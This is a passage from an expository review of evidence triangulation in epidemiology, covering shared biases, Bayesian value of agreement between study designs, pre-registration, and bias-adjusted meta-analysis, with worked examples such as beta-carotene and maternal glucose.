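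The trial estimate should be too high and the genetic estimate slightly too low. Both are above 300 g, so these two studies alone suggest that the true effect is between the two estimates. But any confounding left in the cohorts should make their estimate of 115 g too high, so the true effect would be 115 g or less. These predictions can't all be right if the three approaches are estimating the same effect. Differences in the length and timing of exposure did not resolve the conflict unless the trial was treated as an outlier.

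The prediction for the cohorts may be the one that is wrong. Lawlor and colleagues mention that the cohorts measured fasting glucose only once, and random day-to-day variation would bias their estimate toward the null. To shrink 300 g to 115 g, that variation would have to account for about 62% of the differences in measured glucose between women, since 115/300 is 0.38. The share would have to be even larger if confounding was also inflating the estimate. Alternatively, glucose may have a larger effect per unit in women with gestational diabetes, who were the only participants in the trial.

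Laying out the predictions helps to identify the most useful next study, which would be a trial that monitored glucose in both groups. Lawlor and colleagues doubt anyone will run one, except perhaps in selected groups such as obese women, because doctors now diagnose gestational diabetes at lower glucose levels and have effective treatments for it. They recommend cohorts with continuous glucose monitoring over more of pregnancy, in populations with different confounding, and sibling comparisons if possible. Continuous monitoring would show how much a single measurement misses. If the cohort estimate then rose toward 300 g, the conflict would largely disappear.

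### How the procedure goes wrong

Many approaches have one bias that would exaggerate an effect and another that would hide it. An analyst who decides which bias matters only after seeing the results can blame confounding if the cohort estimate is larger than the others and measurement error if it is smaller, so almost any set of results will seem to fit. The measurement-error explanation for the glucose cohorts has this weakness, and it will deserve much more confidence if repeated measurements support it.

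Even the standard examples are not pure predictions. Lawlor and colleagues chose cases from their own fields, and the Belarus trial had published its findings on BMI years before they wrote down the direction of its bias, so they would already have known those findings. They deliberately picked messy examples, though, which makes it less likely that they were looking for a neat result.

Researchers can also choose approaches because their results agree. Gutierrez and colleagues describe investigators who analyse several negative controls and report only the one that best fits their hypothesis. Researchers can do the same with whole study designs. Suppose an exposure has no effect and an analyst tries six independent comparisons, each as likely to suggest harm as benefit. At least three will suggest harm about two times in three (42 chances in 64). If a paper reported only three of those,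 different approaches would appear to agree. Editors and reviewers who dislike null or unexpected results make this problem worse.

Some biases, often including pleiotropy, have no predictable direction. The sensible entry in the table is then "unknown", and the estimate can't serve as either end of a bracket. If an approach has two biases in opposite directions, the net direction depends on which is larger, so naming only the more familiar one is not enough. Lawlor and colleagues add that some biases become apparent only once the analysis has begun, so researchers need to be able to revise the table in a way that shows readers what changed and when.

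Imprecise studies are easy to misread as agreement. The larger of the breastfeeding studies that compared siblings included 2,734 pairs, but *Breastfeeding is associated with waist-to-height ratio in young adults* notes that only 288 of them had one child who was breastfed and one who was not. If the difference in BMI between two siblings typically varies by about 5 units, a study of 288 pairs can estimate the average effect only to within about 0.6 units. Such a study could easily find "no significant difference" even if breastfeeding had a modest effect.

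*Evidence for human milk as a biological system* describes an analysis that combined this kind of evidence with the Belarus trial and found no significant association between ever being breastfed and later overweight. The paper reasonably calls for more sibling studies. It would be unreasonable to treat the existing ones as separate evidence of no effect, because a result counts as agreement only if it is precise enough to exclude the rival answer.

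### Registering the predictions

One safeguard is to publish the predictions before running the analysis. In their 2024 planning guide, Treur and colleagues recommend registering the overall causal question, the more specific question each method can answer, the key biases and their expected directions, and the results expected with and without a causal effect. Writing down the results expected without an effect is harder, but it prevents researchers from counting every outcome as support.

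One worked example is whether smoking in pregnancy causes depression in the child. If it does, the mother's smoking during pregnancy should predict the child's depression more strongly than the father's smoking does. Genetic variants related to smoking provide a second test. If the mother's variants predict her child's depression even when she didn't smoke during pregnancy, the variants probably affect depression through something other than smoking in pregnancy.

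Treur and colleagues also describe a study by van de Weijer and colleagues of whether more years of education improve wellbeing later in life. The study used a rise in the school leaving age, a sibling comparison, and Mendelian randomization both across the population and within families. The researchers said in advance that they would infer substantial confounding or reverse causation if the results were not significant and consistent. They made an exception for the within-family genetic analysis, which had too few participants to be likely to reach significance, and said they would check only whether its estimate had the same direction as the others. Stating this exception beforehand was better than adding it afterwards, but agreement in direction adds little evidence, because if education had no effect, an imprecise estimate would still match the others' direction about half the time.

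Registration works best when the data do not yet exist. Much triangulation uses published results or public datasets, and registration cannot prove that the researchers had not already looked at them. Gutierrez and colleagues support registration in principle but say that nobody has properly assessed its benefits and drawbacks for triangulation. They also suggest running an analysis under every plausible set of choices, a method called vibration of effects, which makes it harder to hide analyses that didn't fit.

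### The GALENOS meetings

Another safeguard is to let outsiders judge the evidence. GALENOS, an international project funded by the Wellcome Trust, reviews research on anxiety, depression and psychosis, including animal experiments. In *The GALENOS approach to triangulating evidence*, Tonia, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe how the project runs its triangulation meetings. They had searched for existing instructions and found 13 papers that mentioned such meetings, but the only one with practical information on running them came from GALENOS itself.

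If the review team disagrees about the question or which studies are relevant, it holds a preliminary meeting. If the team presents early data there, it must not reveal whether the data support the hypothesis. It records any changes that result from the meeting as amendments to its protocol. Before the main meeting, everyone declares conflicts of interest, and the panel receives tables summarising the human and animal evidence, with provisional judgements about the direction of each bias.

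The people who gathered the evidence then present it to a panel of clinicians, researchers who study humans or animals, specialists in research methods, and people who have lived with mental illness. They answer the panel's questions but take no part in its judgement. The panel first decides whether the human and animal studies point in the same direction. If they don't, it considers which biases might be responsible and what further evidence would help. Tonia and colleagues advise against postponing a decision unless the evidence is highly ambiguous and new data are likely to reduce the uncertainty considerably, because otherwise a panel could keep asking for more data indefinitely.

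At one meeting, a panel considered whether drugs that increase dopamine activity relieve anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure, in people with depression. The panel concluded that the results were consistent with dopamine playing a role, but found no strong evidence that these drugs worked better than others. It recommended developing measures of anhedonia that match more closely between humans and animals, and checking in the next review whether people with more severe anhedonia respond differently.

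GALENOS had held only three of these meetings when Tonia and colleagues wrote, and nobody has tested whether the panels reach more accurate conclusions than the reviewers would alone. The meetings also take a lot of experts' time. They guard well against reviewers favouring their own findings, but less well against hindsight, because the panel receives the results and the bias judgements together and looks for biases that could explain a disagreement after learning that there is one. GALENOS could reduce this problem by asking some panel members to predict the direction of each bias from the studies' methods alone, before they see the results.

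## How much agreement between designs is worth

When several designs agree, readers can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how much more confident to be. Agreement between two designs should raise confidence a lot if they go wrong for separate reasons, but only a little if they are likely to share a bias.

### The odds calculation

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. In this form, Bayes' rule is:

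odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a design gives a positive result with probability 0.8 if an exposure really has an effect, and with probability 0.2 if it doesn't. One positive result then multiplies the odds of an effect by 4. If a second design has the same probabilities and errs independently of the first, the likelihood ratio for two positives is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.2), or 16. Someone who initially thought an effect was 20% likely would end at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

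Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the designs share a bias strong enough to make all of them positive whatever the truth. Otherwise they err independently, as before. The probability of two positives is:

if the effect is real: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.712

if it is not: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232

The likelihood ratio is now only about 3.1, so the same person would end at 43%. The table extends the calculation to more designs. In the middle column, each design independently has a 0.2 chance of such a bias.

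| Designs, all positive | No bias | Separate biases | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 64 | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 69 | 2.3 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 4,800 | 1.4 |

Separate biases make each result less informative, but the evidence still accumulates as more designs agree. If the designs share a bias, the likelihood ratio peaks at two positive results and then falls, and with five it is no higher than with one.

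The possibility of a shared bias also limits how much agreement can be worth. If the chance of a shared bias is s, the probability that all the designs give positive results is at least s when there is no real effect, and at most 1 when there is. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1/s, regardless of the number or quality of the designs. If s = 0.2, the limit is 5.

In practice, only some designs share a bias. Suppose three cohorts share one possible source of confounding, and their results together give a likelihood ratio of 3.0. Adding a fourth cohort with the same result lowers the ratio to 2.6. Adding a positive trial with a separate 0.2 chance of bias raises it to 6.9.

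These probabilities are invented, and epidemiologists rarely have a good estimate of s. For two agreeing designs of this quality to multiply the odds by at least 10, the chance of a shared bias would have to be below about 2.6%. Treating such agreement as strong evidence therefore requires a good reason to think the chance is that low.

### Why unanimity can weaken the case

Imperfect designs should sometimes miss a real effect. In the example, five unbiased designs would all detect a real effect only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), whereas five designs with a shared bias would all report an effect every time. Unanimous positive results are therefore evidence of a shared bias as well as of an effect. For someone who initially gives the effect a 50% chance of being real, the probability of a shared bias rises from 20% to 42% after two positive results and to 60% after five.

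One negative result can then strengthen the case. If four designs are positive and one is negative, the shared bias can't be operating, because it would have made all five positive. The likelihood ratio is 64, compared with 2.3 for five positives. This difference depends heavily on the assumption that the bias makes every design positive. If it makes each design positive only 90% of the time, the ratio for four positives out of five drops to 5.6, which is still higher than the 3.2 for five out of five.

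Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the case of a Roman pot found in Britain that may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is wrong 30% of the time. But in 1% of pots, the potter added the element during manufacture, and the test is then positive 90% of the time wherever the pot was made. As positive tests accumulate, the probability that the pot is British peaks at about 95% after five tests, then falls back toward 50%.

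Their second problem is about police identity parades. In experiments, witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time. Gunn and colleagues estimated that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. Suppose 1% of parades are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges voted to condemn him.

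Epidemiology differs from these problems in two ways. First, a biased identity parade gives no information about guilt, but a confounded study may still give a larger estimate when the effect is real. Gunn and colleagues found that if the test can still discriminate somewhat in the contaminated pots, confidence falls for a while as agreeing results accumulate and then rises again. Second, unanimity is suspicious only when each study could easily have missed the effect. All 36 of the inquiries Hill counted linked smoking with lung cancer, and this was no reason for suspicion, because even a modest study will usually detect a ninefold risk. But while Fisher's gene remained a serious possibility, it could have biased all of them, so a 37th inquiry of the same kind would have added almost nothing. Cornfield's calculation and the animal experiments helped more because they made this shared bias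 less likely.

### Statins and the HMGCR gene

As with blood pressure, a trial and a genetic study of cholesterol can share a bias if the drug and the variants act on the same protein. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by blocking HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol. Some variants of HMGCR, the gene for this enzyme, have much the same effect as a weak, lifelong dose of a statin. Researchers can use either random assignment to a statin or an HMGCR variant as an instrument for LDL, to estimate how much LDL itself contributes to coronary disease.

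Both estimates assume that blocking the enzyme affects the heart only through LDL. Lawlor and colleagues point to some evidence that statins also change a wide range of other lipids and fatty acids, though nobody knew whether those changes were independent of LDL or affected the heart. Suppose some of them are and do, so that blocking the enzyme enough to lower LDL by 1 mmol/L reduces the log of coronary risk by 0.2 through LDL and by a further 0.1 through other fats. The trial and the genetic study will then agree on a relative risk of 0.74, when the true figure for LDL is 0.82, because the whole reduction of 0.3 is attributed to LDL in both.

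Lawlor and colleagues therefore advise against triangulating these two studies and would instead compare the statin trial with genetic variants that lower LDL by a different route. Those variants may have bypass effects too, but there is no reason for them to be the same size. In the example, an unbiased variant in another gene would give 0.82, and the gap between that and the trial's estimate would reveal the problem.

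Whether the two studies share a bias depends on the question. If the question is whether blocking HMG-CoA reductase prevents heart disease, an effect through other fats counts towards the answer, so it doesn't bias either study. Agreement between the trial and the genetic study is then useful evidence, because dropout from the trial can't affect the genetic result and ancestry can't confound the trial.

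### Shared data, records and researchers

Designs can also share a bias because they use the same data. Wolters gives the example of a data source that misclassifies the outcome, which could bias the results of several methods in the same direction. If a cohort analysis, a natural experiment and a genetic study all take dementia diagnoses from the same hospital records, all three depend on the same doctors noticing cases. Wolters therefore recommends varying the data as well as the methods.

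A shared bias can also make designs falsely agree that there is no effect, and the same arithmetic applies with "effect" and "no effect" swapped. In the Swedish study of paracetamol and autism, for example, under-recording could have masked a small effect in both the whole-cohort and sibling analyses, so their agreement is only weak evidence against a small effect.

Research teams are another possible source of shared bias. The positive shingles vaccine studies, for example, all came from one group. Wolters mentions that studies are less likely to replicate when independent researchers repeat them than when the original investigators do. He suggests bringing in outside researchers for parts of a project. Sponsors can similarly bias studies by different teams.

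Independence of this kind is a matter of degree. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, compare a second result from the same team using new apparatus with one from a new team using new apparatus. The new team's result is more independent, but the two teams may still share a flawed assumption or face journals that prefer positive findings.

Statisticians can partly check whether estimates are different enough for their agreement to be informative. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) describes a method that divides the squared difference between two estimates by the squared difference that chance alone would produce. A large ratio suggests error beyond chance. If the two estimates come from nearly the same calculation on the same data, both numbers are close to zero and the ratio is unstable. The method can't detect a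 bias that shifts every estimate by the same amount, because subtracting one estimate from the other cancels it.

### When varied evidence confirms less

Philosophers call the principle behind triangulation the variety-of-evidence thesis. It holds that, other things being equal, more diverse evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. Several philosophers have built mathematical models to test the thesis, and in most of these models it sometimes fails.

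Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, assume that an instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives positive results at a fixed rate whatever the truth. Suppose an instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one is positive 20% of the time. Two positives from separate instruments multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by 5.1, but two from the same instrument multiply them by 7.3. A randomizer that is usually negative would seldom give two positives in a row, so getting two is good evidence that the instrument works. In their model, two positives from one instrument are stronger evidence than one from each of two instruments whenever the chance that an instrument is unreliable, multiplied by the chance that an unreliable one gives a negative result, is more than a half. In this example the product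 is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

This result has little application to epidemiology, because a confounded cohort tends to repeat its error rather than give random results. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, makes a similar criticism and treats an unreliable source as systematically biased. With the same numbers, a second positive from the same source then adds nothing, so the likelihood ratio stays at 2.25, while two separate sources still give 5.1.

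The thesis still has exceptions. Claveau also modelled sources that share only some of their reasons for being unreliable, and found that making them slightly more independent could reduce confirmation. In that model, this happened only when the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, and few people would rely on such sources.

Claveau and Grenier then showed that the failures are more widespread. They distinguish two kinds of variety. Evidence can come from sources that would be unreliable for different reasons, or it can test different consequences of the hypothesis. Triangulation requires the first kind, and in their model completely separate sources always confirm more than completely shared ones. Testing different consequences is less dependable. In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts at 50% probability and the source is 75% likely to be reliable. Each consequence holds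 a third of the time if the hypothesis is true, and almost never if it is false. One positive result raises the hypothesis's probability to 79%, but a second positive from the same source, about a different consequence, lowers it to 67%. The two consequences were unlikely to both hold even if the hypothesis was true, so a bias toward positive results becomes the better explanation.

Berkson's complaint that the cohorts linked smoking with too many diseases followed this pattern. His reasoning was sound, but it assumed that smoking was unlikely to cause so many diseases and that the cohorts were likely to show links whether or not smoking caused the diseases. The negative control, deaths from accidents, violence and suicide, counted against the second assumption.

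When Claveau and Grenier allowed partial independence, a small increase in the variety of consequences failed to strengthen confirmation in about 28% of the combinations of values they examined. For the reliability of sources, the figure was at most 12%. Because some combinations are much more realistic than others, these percentages don't measure the chances of failure in real research. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is a rule of thumb with exceptions.

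Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, use a more realistic kind of bias. Their biased source, such as a company-sponsored trial, is positive too often but can still give a negative result, and their unbiased source makes random errors. Whether to replicate or vary depends only on which source has the higher likelihood ratio for a positive result. If the biased source has the higher ratio, replication is better, however likely bias is. That could happen if sponsored trials were much better at detecting real effects and gave only a few more false positives. A confounded cohort study usually has the lower ratio, because confounding adds false positives without making true positives much more frequent. Under this model, variety is better for most of the biases that worry epidemiologists.

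### Voting among methods

*Vindicating methodological triangulation* (Heesen, Bright and Zucker, 2016) defends triangulation without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. Its model comes from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who wanted to know what Black households in Philadelphia earned in the 1890s. No written accounts existed, so he used four doubtful methods, including asking the family and judging from the appearance of the home. As Heesen and colleagues read his work, he accepted an income bracket when at least three methods agreed on it.

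In Heesen and colleagues' model, each method votes for one answer, and the researcher accepts the most popular, breaking ties at random. They compare this with trusting one method picked at random. Suppose there are four possible answers and three methods, one of which is always right while the other two guess at random. The vote is right 9 times in 16 and the single method 8 times in 16. The advantage is small, but Heesen and colleagues chose this case to be as unfavourable to triangulation as possible. If every method is more likely to pick the right answer than any particular wrong one, the vote does better, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the number of methods grows.

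The argument has two premises that often fail in epidemiology. The first is that researchers have no idea which method to trust. Heesen and colleagues accept that anyone who knows which method is best should just use that one, and epidemiologists often have good reason to prefer one. On vitamin E, a majority vote would have favored the two 1993 cohorts over the trials.

The other premise is that methods err independently. If the two guessing methods always make the same guess, they outvote the perfect method whenever they are wrong, so the vote is right only 4 times in 16, half as often as a method picked at random. Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work, and suggest counting two methods that almost always agree as one. That is sensible, but it requires knowing whether the methods agree because they share an error or because both are right.

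*Against methodological gambling* (Trpin) objects to breaking ties at random. With three possible answers and the same three methods, the vote is right 17 times in 27, compared with 15 for a method chosen at random, but the vote also scores 15 if lucky guesses in ties are excluded. Trpin recommends withholding judgement when no answer has the most votes. Most epidemiologists would do that anyway, as Lawlor and colleagues did on maternal glucose and birthweight. Withholding judgement in ties does not protect against a shared bias, because a shared bias makes the methods agree.

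The philosopher Jacob Stegenga raised a more basic doubt in 2012. According to Trpin, Stegenga accepts that triangulation may be valuable when methods agree, but denies that they often do. Heesen and colleagues add that he accused its defenders of picking historical cases in which triangulation succeeded. Disagreement is common in epidemiology, as the studies of Lp(a), alcohol and shingles vaccination show. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that different designs will usually converge, but less so for Lawlor and colleagues, who also use disagreements to find out which bias to investigate next. A harder problem, which Heesen and colleagues also trace to Stegenga, is that researchers may be unable to tell whether their methods are independent, and the value of s in the odds calculation depends on whether they are.

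Social scientists have also criticised the term "triangulation". The sociologist Martyn Hammersley has argued that researchers use it for several activities, not all of which are attempts to check a result. Lawlor and colleagues acknowledge complaints that the word no longer reflects its meaning in surveying and lacks clear criteria, and they wrote their five criteria partly in response. They defend the comparison with surveying, but it is imperfect because epidemiologists have to argue about how their biases are related, whereas surveyors know the geometry that connects their measurements.

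### Evidential Pluralism

Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, defend Evidential Pluralism, a theory that requires one kind of variety in the evidence. According to the theory, establishing that an exposure causes a disease requires establishing both that the two are correlated and that some mechanism links them and can account for the size of the correlation. Association studies, such as cohorts and trials, test for the correlation. Mechanistic studies investigate the steps in between, such as changes in the lining of smokers' airways.

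The argument assumes that the two kinds of study have different weaknesses and can therefore be used to check each other. An association may be due to confounding, and evidence about the mechanism helps to show whether it is. A mechanism may have no overall effect because another one cancels it, and an association study can reveal that. A good trial provides evidence of both an association and a mechanism, because randomization makes confounding an unlikely explanation for the association and so suggests that some mechanism produces it. The theory therefore doesn't require a laboratory study with every trial.

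Critics reply that mechanistic reasoning has a poor record. Jones and colleagues cite Jeremy Howick's examples of bloodletting, putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, and drugs for irregular heartbeat, all of which seemed to make biological sense. More recently, the US Food and Drug Administration gave accelerated approval, largely on mechanistic evidence, to the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which was later abandoned. Other critics worry that weighing more kinds of evidence takes more judgement, which leaves more room for bias and commercial pressure.

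Jones and colleagues answer that "mechanistic" describes what a study is about, not how researchers carry it out. A mechanistic study can be a trial, an animal experiment or a computer model, and reviewers can assess each for bias in the usual way. They argue that requiring reviewers to consider all the relevant studies makes it harder to select convenient ones. They also point out that Evidential Pluralism is stricter than the usual approach, since it requires confidence that further research won't overturn the conclusion.

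These are good reasons not to dismiss mechanistic studies, but they don't show that these studies are independent of the associations they are supposed to check. Vitamin E had both a correlation and a plausible mechanism. It's fair to object that nobody had shown the mechanism was strong enough to cut heart disease by a third, but few accepted causes would pass that test either. More importantly, researchers often look for a mechanism after someone has reported an association, and biology is complicated enough that they can usually find one. If they would find a plausible mechanism for 90% of real effects and 70% of false ones, finding one multiplies the odds that an effect is real by only about 1.3. Applying substances from cigarette smoke to animals was a much better test, because the animals might not have developed tumours.

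## Combining biased studies into one estimate

Doctors and regulators often need to know how large an effect is, as well as whether it exists. Meta-analysis gives a single figure, but it averages the studies' biases along with their results. Statisticians have tried to avoid this by correcting each study before averaging, by combining separate tests within one study, and by weighting analyses by whether they pass a check in the data. All of these methods depend on good information about bias.

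### What ordinary pooling does with bias

Ordinary meta-analysis weights each study by its precision. Let y be a study's estimate (for relative risks, the logarithm) and s its standard error, which is about a quarter of the width of the 95% interval. Then:

pooled estimate = Σ(y/s²) / Σ(1/s²)

Suppose an exposure has no effect. One trial correctly finds a relative risk of 1.00 with a standard error of 0.10, and four confounded cohorts each find 0.80 with a standard error of 0.05. Each cohort gets four times the trial's weight, so the pooled relative risk is 0.81, with an interval (0.77 to 0.85) that excludes the true relative risk of 1.00.

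Giving weaker designs less weight doesn't help much. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme that gives randomized trials a weight of 1, registry-based studies 0.5 and case series 0.2. The scheme assumes that reviewers have already removed the biases or that the biases average to zero. In the example, halving the cohorts' weight changes the pooled result from 0.81 to 0.82, and cutting the weight to a fifth gives 0.84.

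### Correcting each study before pooling

*Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) describes a method for shifting each study's estimate by its likely bias and widening its interval to reflect uncertainty about that bias. Reviewers first write down the target question and describe an idealised version of each study, with the same aims but no flaws. They compare the real study with the idealised one to find internal biases, such as uneven dropout, and the idealised study with the target question to find external biases, such as a different dose or population.

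Assessors judge the total bias in each study, μ, and their uncertainty about it, σ. The pooled result is:

adjusted estimate = Σw(y − μ) / Σw, where w = 1/(s² + σ² + τ²)

Here τ² is any disagreement between studies that the adjustments don't explain. In the example, suppose the assessors think confounding lowered each cohort's log relative risk by 0.15, give or take 0.10. Each cohort's estimate moves from 0.80 to 0.93, and its weight falls to slightly less than the trial's. The pooled relative risk becomes 0.95 (0.86 to 1.04). The interval includes the true value, even though the assessors underestimated the bias.

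The values of μ and σ usually come from expert opinion. In *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, assessors discussed each study together, then separately marked a range for each bias that they considered twice as likely to contain the true value as not. A range of 0.4 to 0.8 centres on about 0.57, so a reported ratio of 0.30 would become about 0.53. Assessors can also mark a range so wide that the study has almost no influence. *Dietary energy density and adiposity* gives the example of a study of adults when the question is about children.

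Turner and colleagues tested the method on anti-D, an injection that stops a Rhesus-negative woman's immune system from developing antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the eight studies was a randomized trial. Adjusting for bias moved the combined estimate about 10% further from the null and almost tripled its variance, which makes the interval about 1.7 times as wide. The adjustment can therefore make an estimated effect larger, and the wider interval better reflects the uncertainty.

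The pooling formula treats the assessors' mistakes in different studies as independent, but assessors who misjudge the confounding in one cohort will probably misjudge it in the others. If they make the same mistake in all four cohorts of the example, the correct interval is wider, at 0.84 to 1.11 around an estimate of 0.97. The cohorts' combined weight could then never exceed that of the single trial, however many cohorts were added.

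### Beta-carotene and heart disease

In 2024 a team at the University of Bristol applied this approach to beta-carotene and coronary heart disease.

| Evidence | Relative risk |
|---|---|
| Five randomized trials | 1.00 (0.98 to 1.01) |
| One Mendelian randomization study | 1.02 (0.98 to 1.07) |
| Thirteen observational studies, adjusted by regression | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.91) |
| All designs, after correction for bias | 1.01 (0.99 to 1.02) |

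After correction, results from the three designs agreed that beta-carotene has little or no effect. That conclusion is very likely right, but the trials had already established it. The final interval is about as wide as the trials' own, so the other fourteen studies added almost nothing. Even ordinary pooling of the first three rows gives 1.00, because the trials have about 87% of the weight. The correction makes more difference to a random-effects analysis, which would give about 0.96 without it because it spreads the weight more evenly when results disagree.

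*Triangulation example*, a software tutorial from the Medical Research Council's epidemiology unit in Bristol, uses the same data to show how to convert a verbal rating of bias into a number. A "critical" bias shifts the log relative risk by 0.36 and adds 0.2 to its variance. If a study found a relative risk of 0.83 and had one critical bias exaggerating the benefit, the adjusted estimate would be 1.19, and the added variance alone would give an interval of about 0.5 to 2.9. That result is compatible with the trials, but also with beta-carotene halving or doubling the risk of heart disease.

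These numbers are also fairly crude. According to the manual by McGuinness, Jones and Shapland, *Package 'triangulate'*, the software uses the same values for every kind of bias unless the analyst changes them, so by default a "critical" rating for dropout counts as much as one for confounding. The choice of values can change the result considerably. In an example with invented data from MRC IEU's *Sensitivity Analyses in Triangulate*, an estimate of 0.25 on the log scale (a relative risk of 1.28) falls to 0.08 (1.08) under moderate assumptions and to −0.01 (0.99) under stricter ones.

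### Adjusting studies into agreement

The large beta-carotene trials reported their results in the 1990s, so anyone rating the observational studies in 2024 could have known how far the observational estimates needed to move to match them. If assessors, even unconsciously, choose the bias that produces a match, the agreement is not evidence for the adjusted estimates.

Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) prove a mathematical version of this objection in *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*. They consider one trial and many observational studies whose average bias is unknown. If analysts estimate that average bias from the gap between the observational studies and the trial, the combined estimate is exactly the trial's estimate, but the calculated uncertainty still shrinks as if the observational studies had contributed to it.

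This happens because the observational studies estimate only the sum of the effect and their average bias. In the earlier example, the four cohorts give a log relative risk of −0.22. That could be a real effect with no bias, or a bias of −0.22 with no effect, and only the trial can distinguish the two. An analyst who used the trial to estimate the bias and then pooled everything would report a relative risk of 1.00 (0.95 to 1.05), but the evidence supports only the trial's own estimate of 1.00 (0.82 to 1.22).

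Observational studies improve the estimate if their biases average to zero. Wu and colleagues connect this assumption with arguments for triangulation, and say there is usually no reason to believe it. Choosing designs with opposite biases makes the assumption more reasonable, but the biases may still differ in size.

Reviewers can estimate the bias from observational studies of exposures known to have no effect, which work like negative controls. For beta-carotene, the natural candidates are other vitamins that showed no benefit in trials. If cohort studies of those vitamins found an average relative risk of 0.85, reviewers could divide the beta-carotene estimate of 0.83 by 0.85 to get a corrected estimate of 0.98, without using the beta-carotene trials.

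The method requires the biases in both sets of studies to come from the same distribution. That isn't guaranteed even for vitamins, because blood levels of vitamin C were more closely tied to deprivation than those of vitamin E. Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulations and on partly artificial data from a water-use experiment, so its performance on health data is still unknown.

Another option is to calculate how large the bias would have to be to explain the result, as Cornfield did for smoking, rather than guess how large it is. The R package *multibiasmeta* does this for a meta-analysis and can allow for publication bias at the same time. Readers can then decide whether a bias of that size is plausible.

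### Correcting several biases at once

When one study has several biases, the order in which analysts correct them can change the answer. Suppose a study finds a log relative risk of −0.30. Confounding contributed −0.10, and measurement error halved the association. If measurement error acted on the confounded association, analysts should first double −0.30 and then remove the confounding, which gives −0.50, or a relative risk of 0.61. Removing the confounding first and then doubling gives −0.40, or a relative risk of 0.67.

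Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, explain that analysts who correct biases one at a time should start with the last to occur and work backwards. Often nobody knows the order in which the biases occurred. They recommend correcting all the biases simultaneously, using a model of how the true exposure, outcome and confounders relate to the recorded data. Analysts use the model to generate plausible versions of the complete, accurate data and estimate the effect from those.

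One example is a study of the effect of any breastfeeding on asthma at age six in a cohort of 5,279 Australian infants. Parents may have misreported both breastfeeding and asthma, the researchers had no data on high blood pressure in pregnancy, and families may have dropped out for reasons related to asthma. These problems can interact, so studying each one separately could misrepresent the total bias. Correcting for them all at once still requires outside information about how strong each bias is.

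The Bristol software corrects for bias in steps. According to NIHR Bristol BRC's *Reducing bias in research*, a project at the centre is now comparing stepwise with simultaneous correction, using simulations and two real questions. One is how beta-carotene relates to heart disease, and the other is whether a Mediterranean diet improves survival from breast cancer. The choice of method may hardly affect the beta-carotene estimate, which depends mostly on the trials, so the breast cancer question could be more informative.

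### Evidence factors

In 2010, the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed evidence factors, which are separate tests of the same causal claim within a single study, each open to a different bias. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect and no bias. The analyst then combines the p-values.

The nickel refinery that Hill described shows how this could work. One test compares the workers' cancer deaths with national rates, which could mislead if refinery workers smoked more than other men. The other compares men who started before the 1923 change in processes with men who started later. Smoking is much less likely to explain the difference between these groups, though the later starters had less time to develop cancer. The tests also use different information, because the first depends on how many workers died and the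 second on which ones.

Suppose the two p-values are 0.04 and 0.06. A formula devised by Ronald Fisher, the critic of the smoking evidence, combines them. If P is the product of two independent p-values:

combined p-value = P × (1 − ln P)

Here P is 0.0024 and the combined p-value is about 0.017, which is stronger evidence than either test provides alone.

Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling point out in *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) that the analyses must not share a source of bias. A second, statistical condition is that, if the exposure has no effect, the p-values must not be jointly small more often than independent ones would be. Comparing smokers with non-smokers, and then heavy smokers with light smokers, could satisfy the statistical condition but not the first, because Fisher's hypothetical gene could bias both comparisons.

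A combined p-value can be small even when the tests disagree. If one p-value is 0.0001 because of confounding and the other is 0.60, the combined value is about 0.0006. Readers therefore need to see the separate p-values too. Evidence factors test only whether there is an effect, not how large it is. Bhattacharya and colleagues mention a 2024 test that requires only one of several causal models to be correct, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect either.

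### Weighting models by a test in the data

Bhattacharya and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect's size accurately even if some of the analyses were wrong. They start with several causal models of the same dataset, such as one that adjusts for measured confounders and another that uses an instrument. If model k is correct, its estimate ψₖ equals the true effect, θ.

Each model also has a test quantity, βₖ, calculated from the data. Under some background assumptions, a βₖ of zero means that the model is correct. The combined estimate is:

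ψ = Σwₖψₖ, where wₖ = e^(−(βₖ/a)²) / Σⱼe^(−(βⱼ/a)²)

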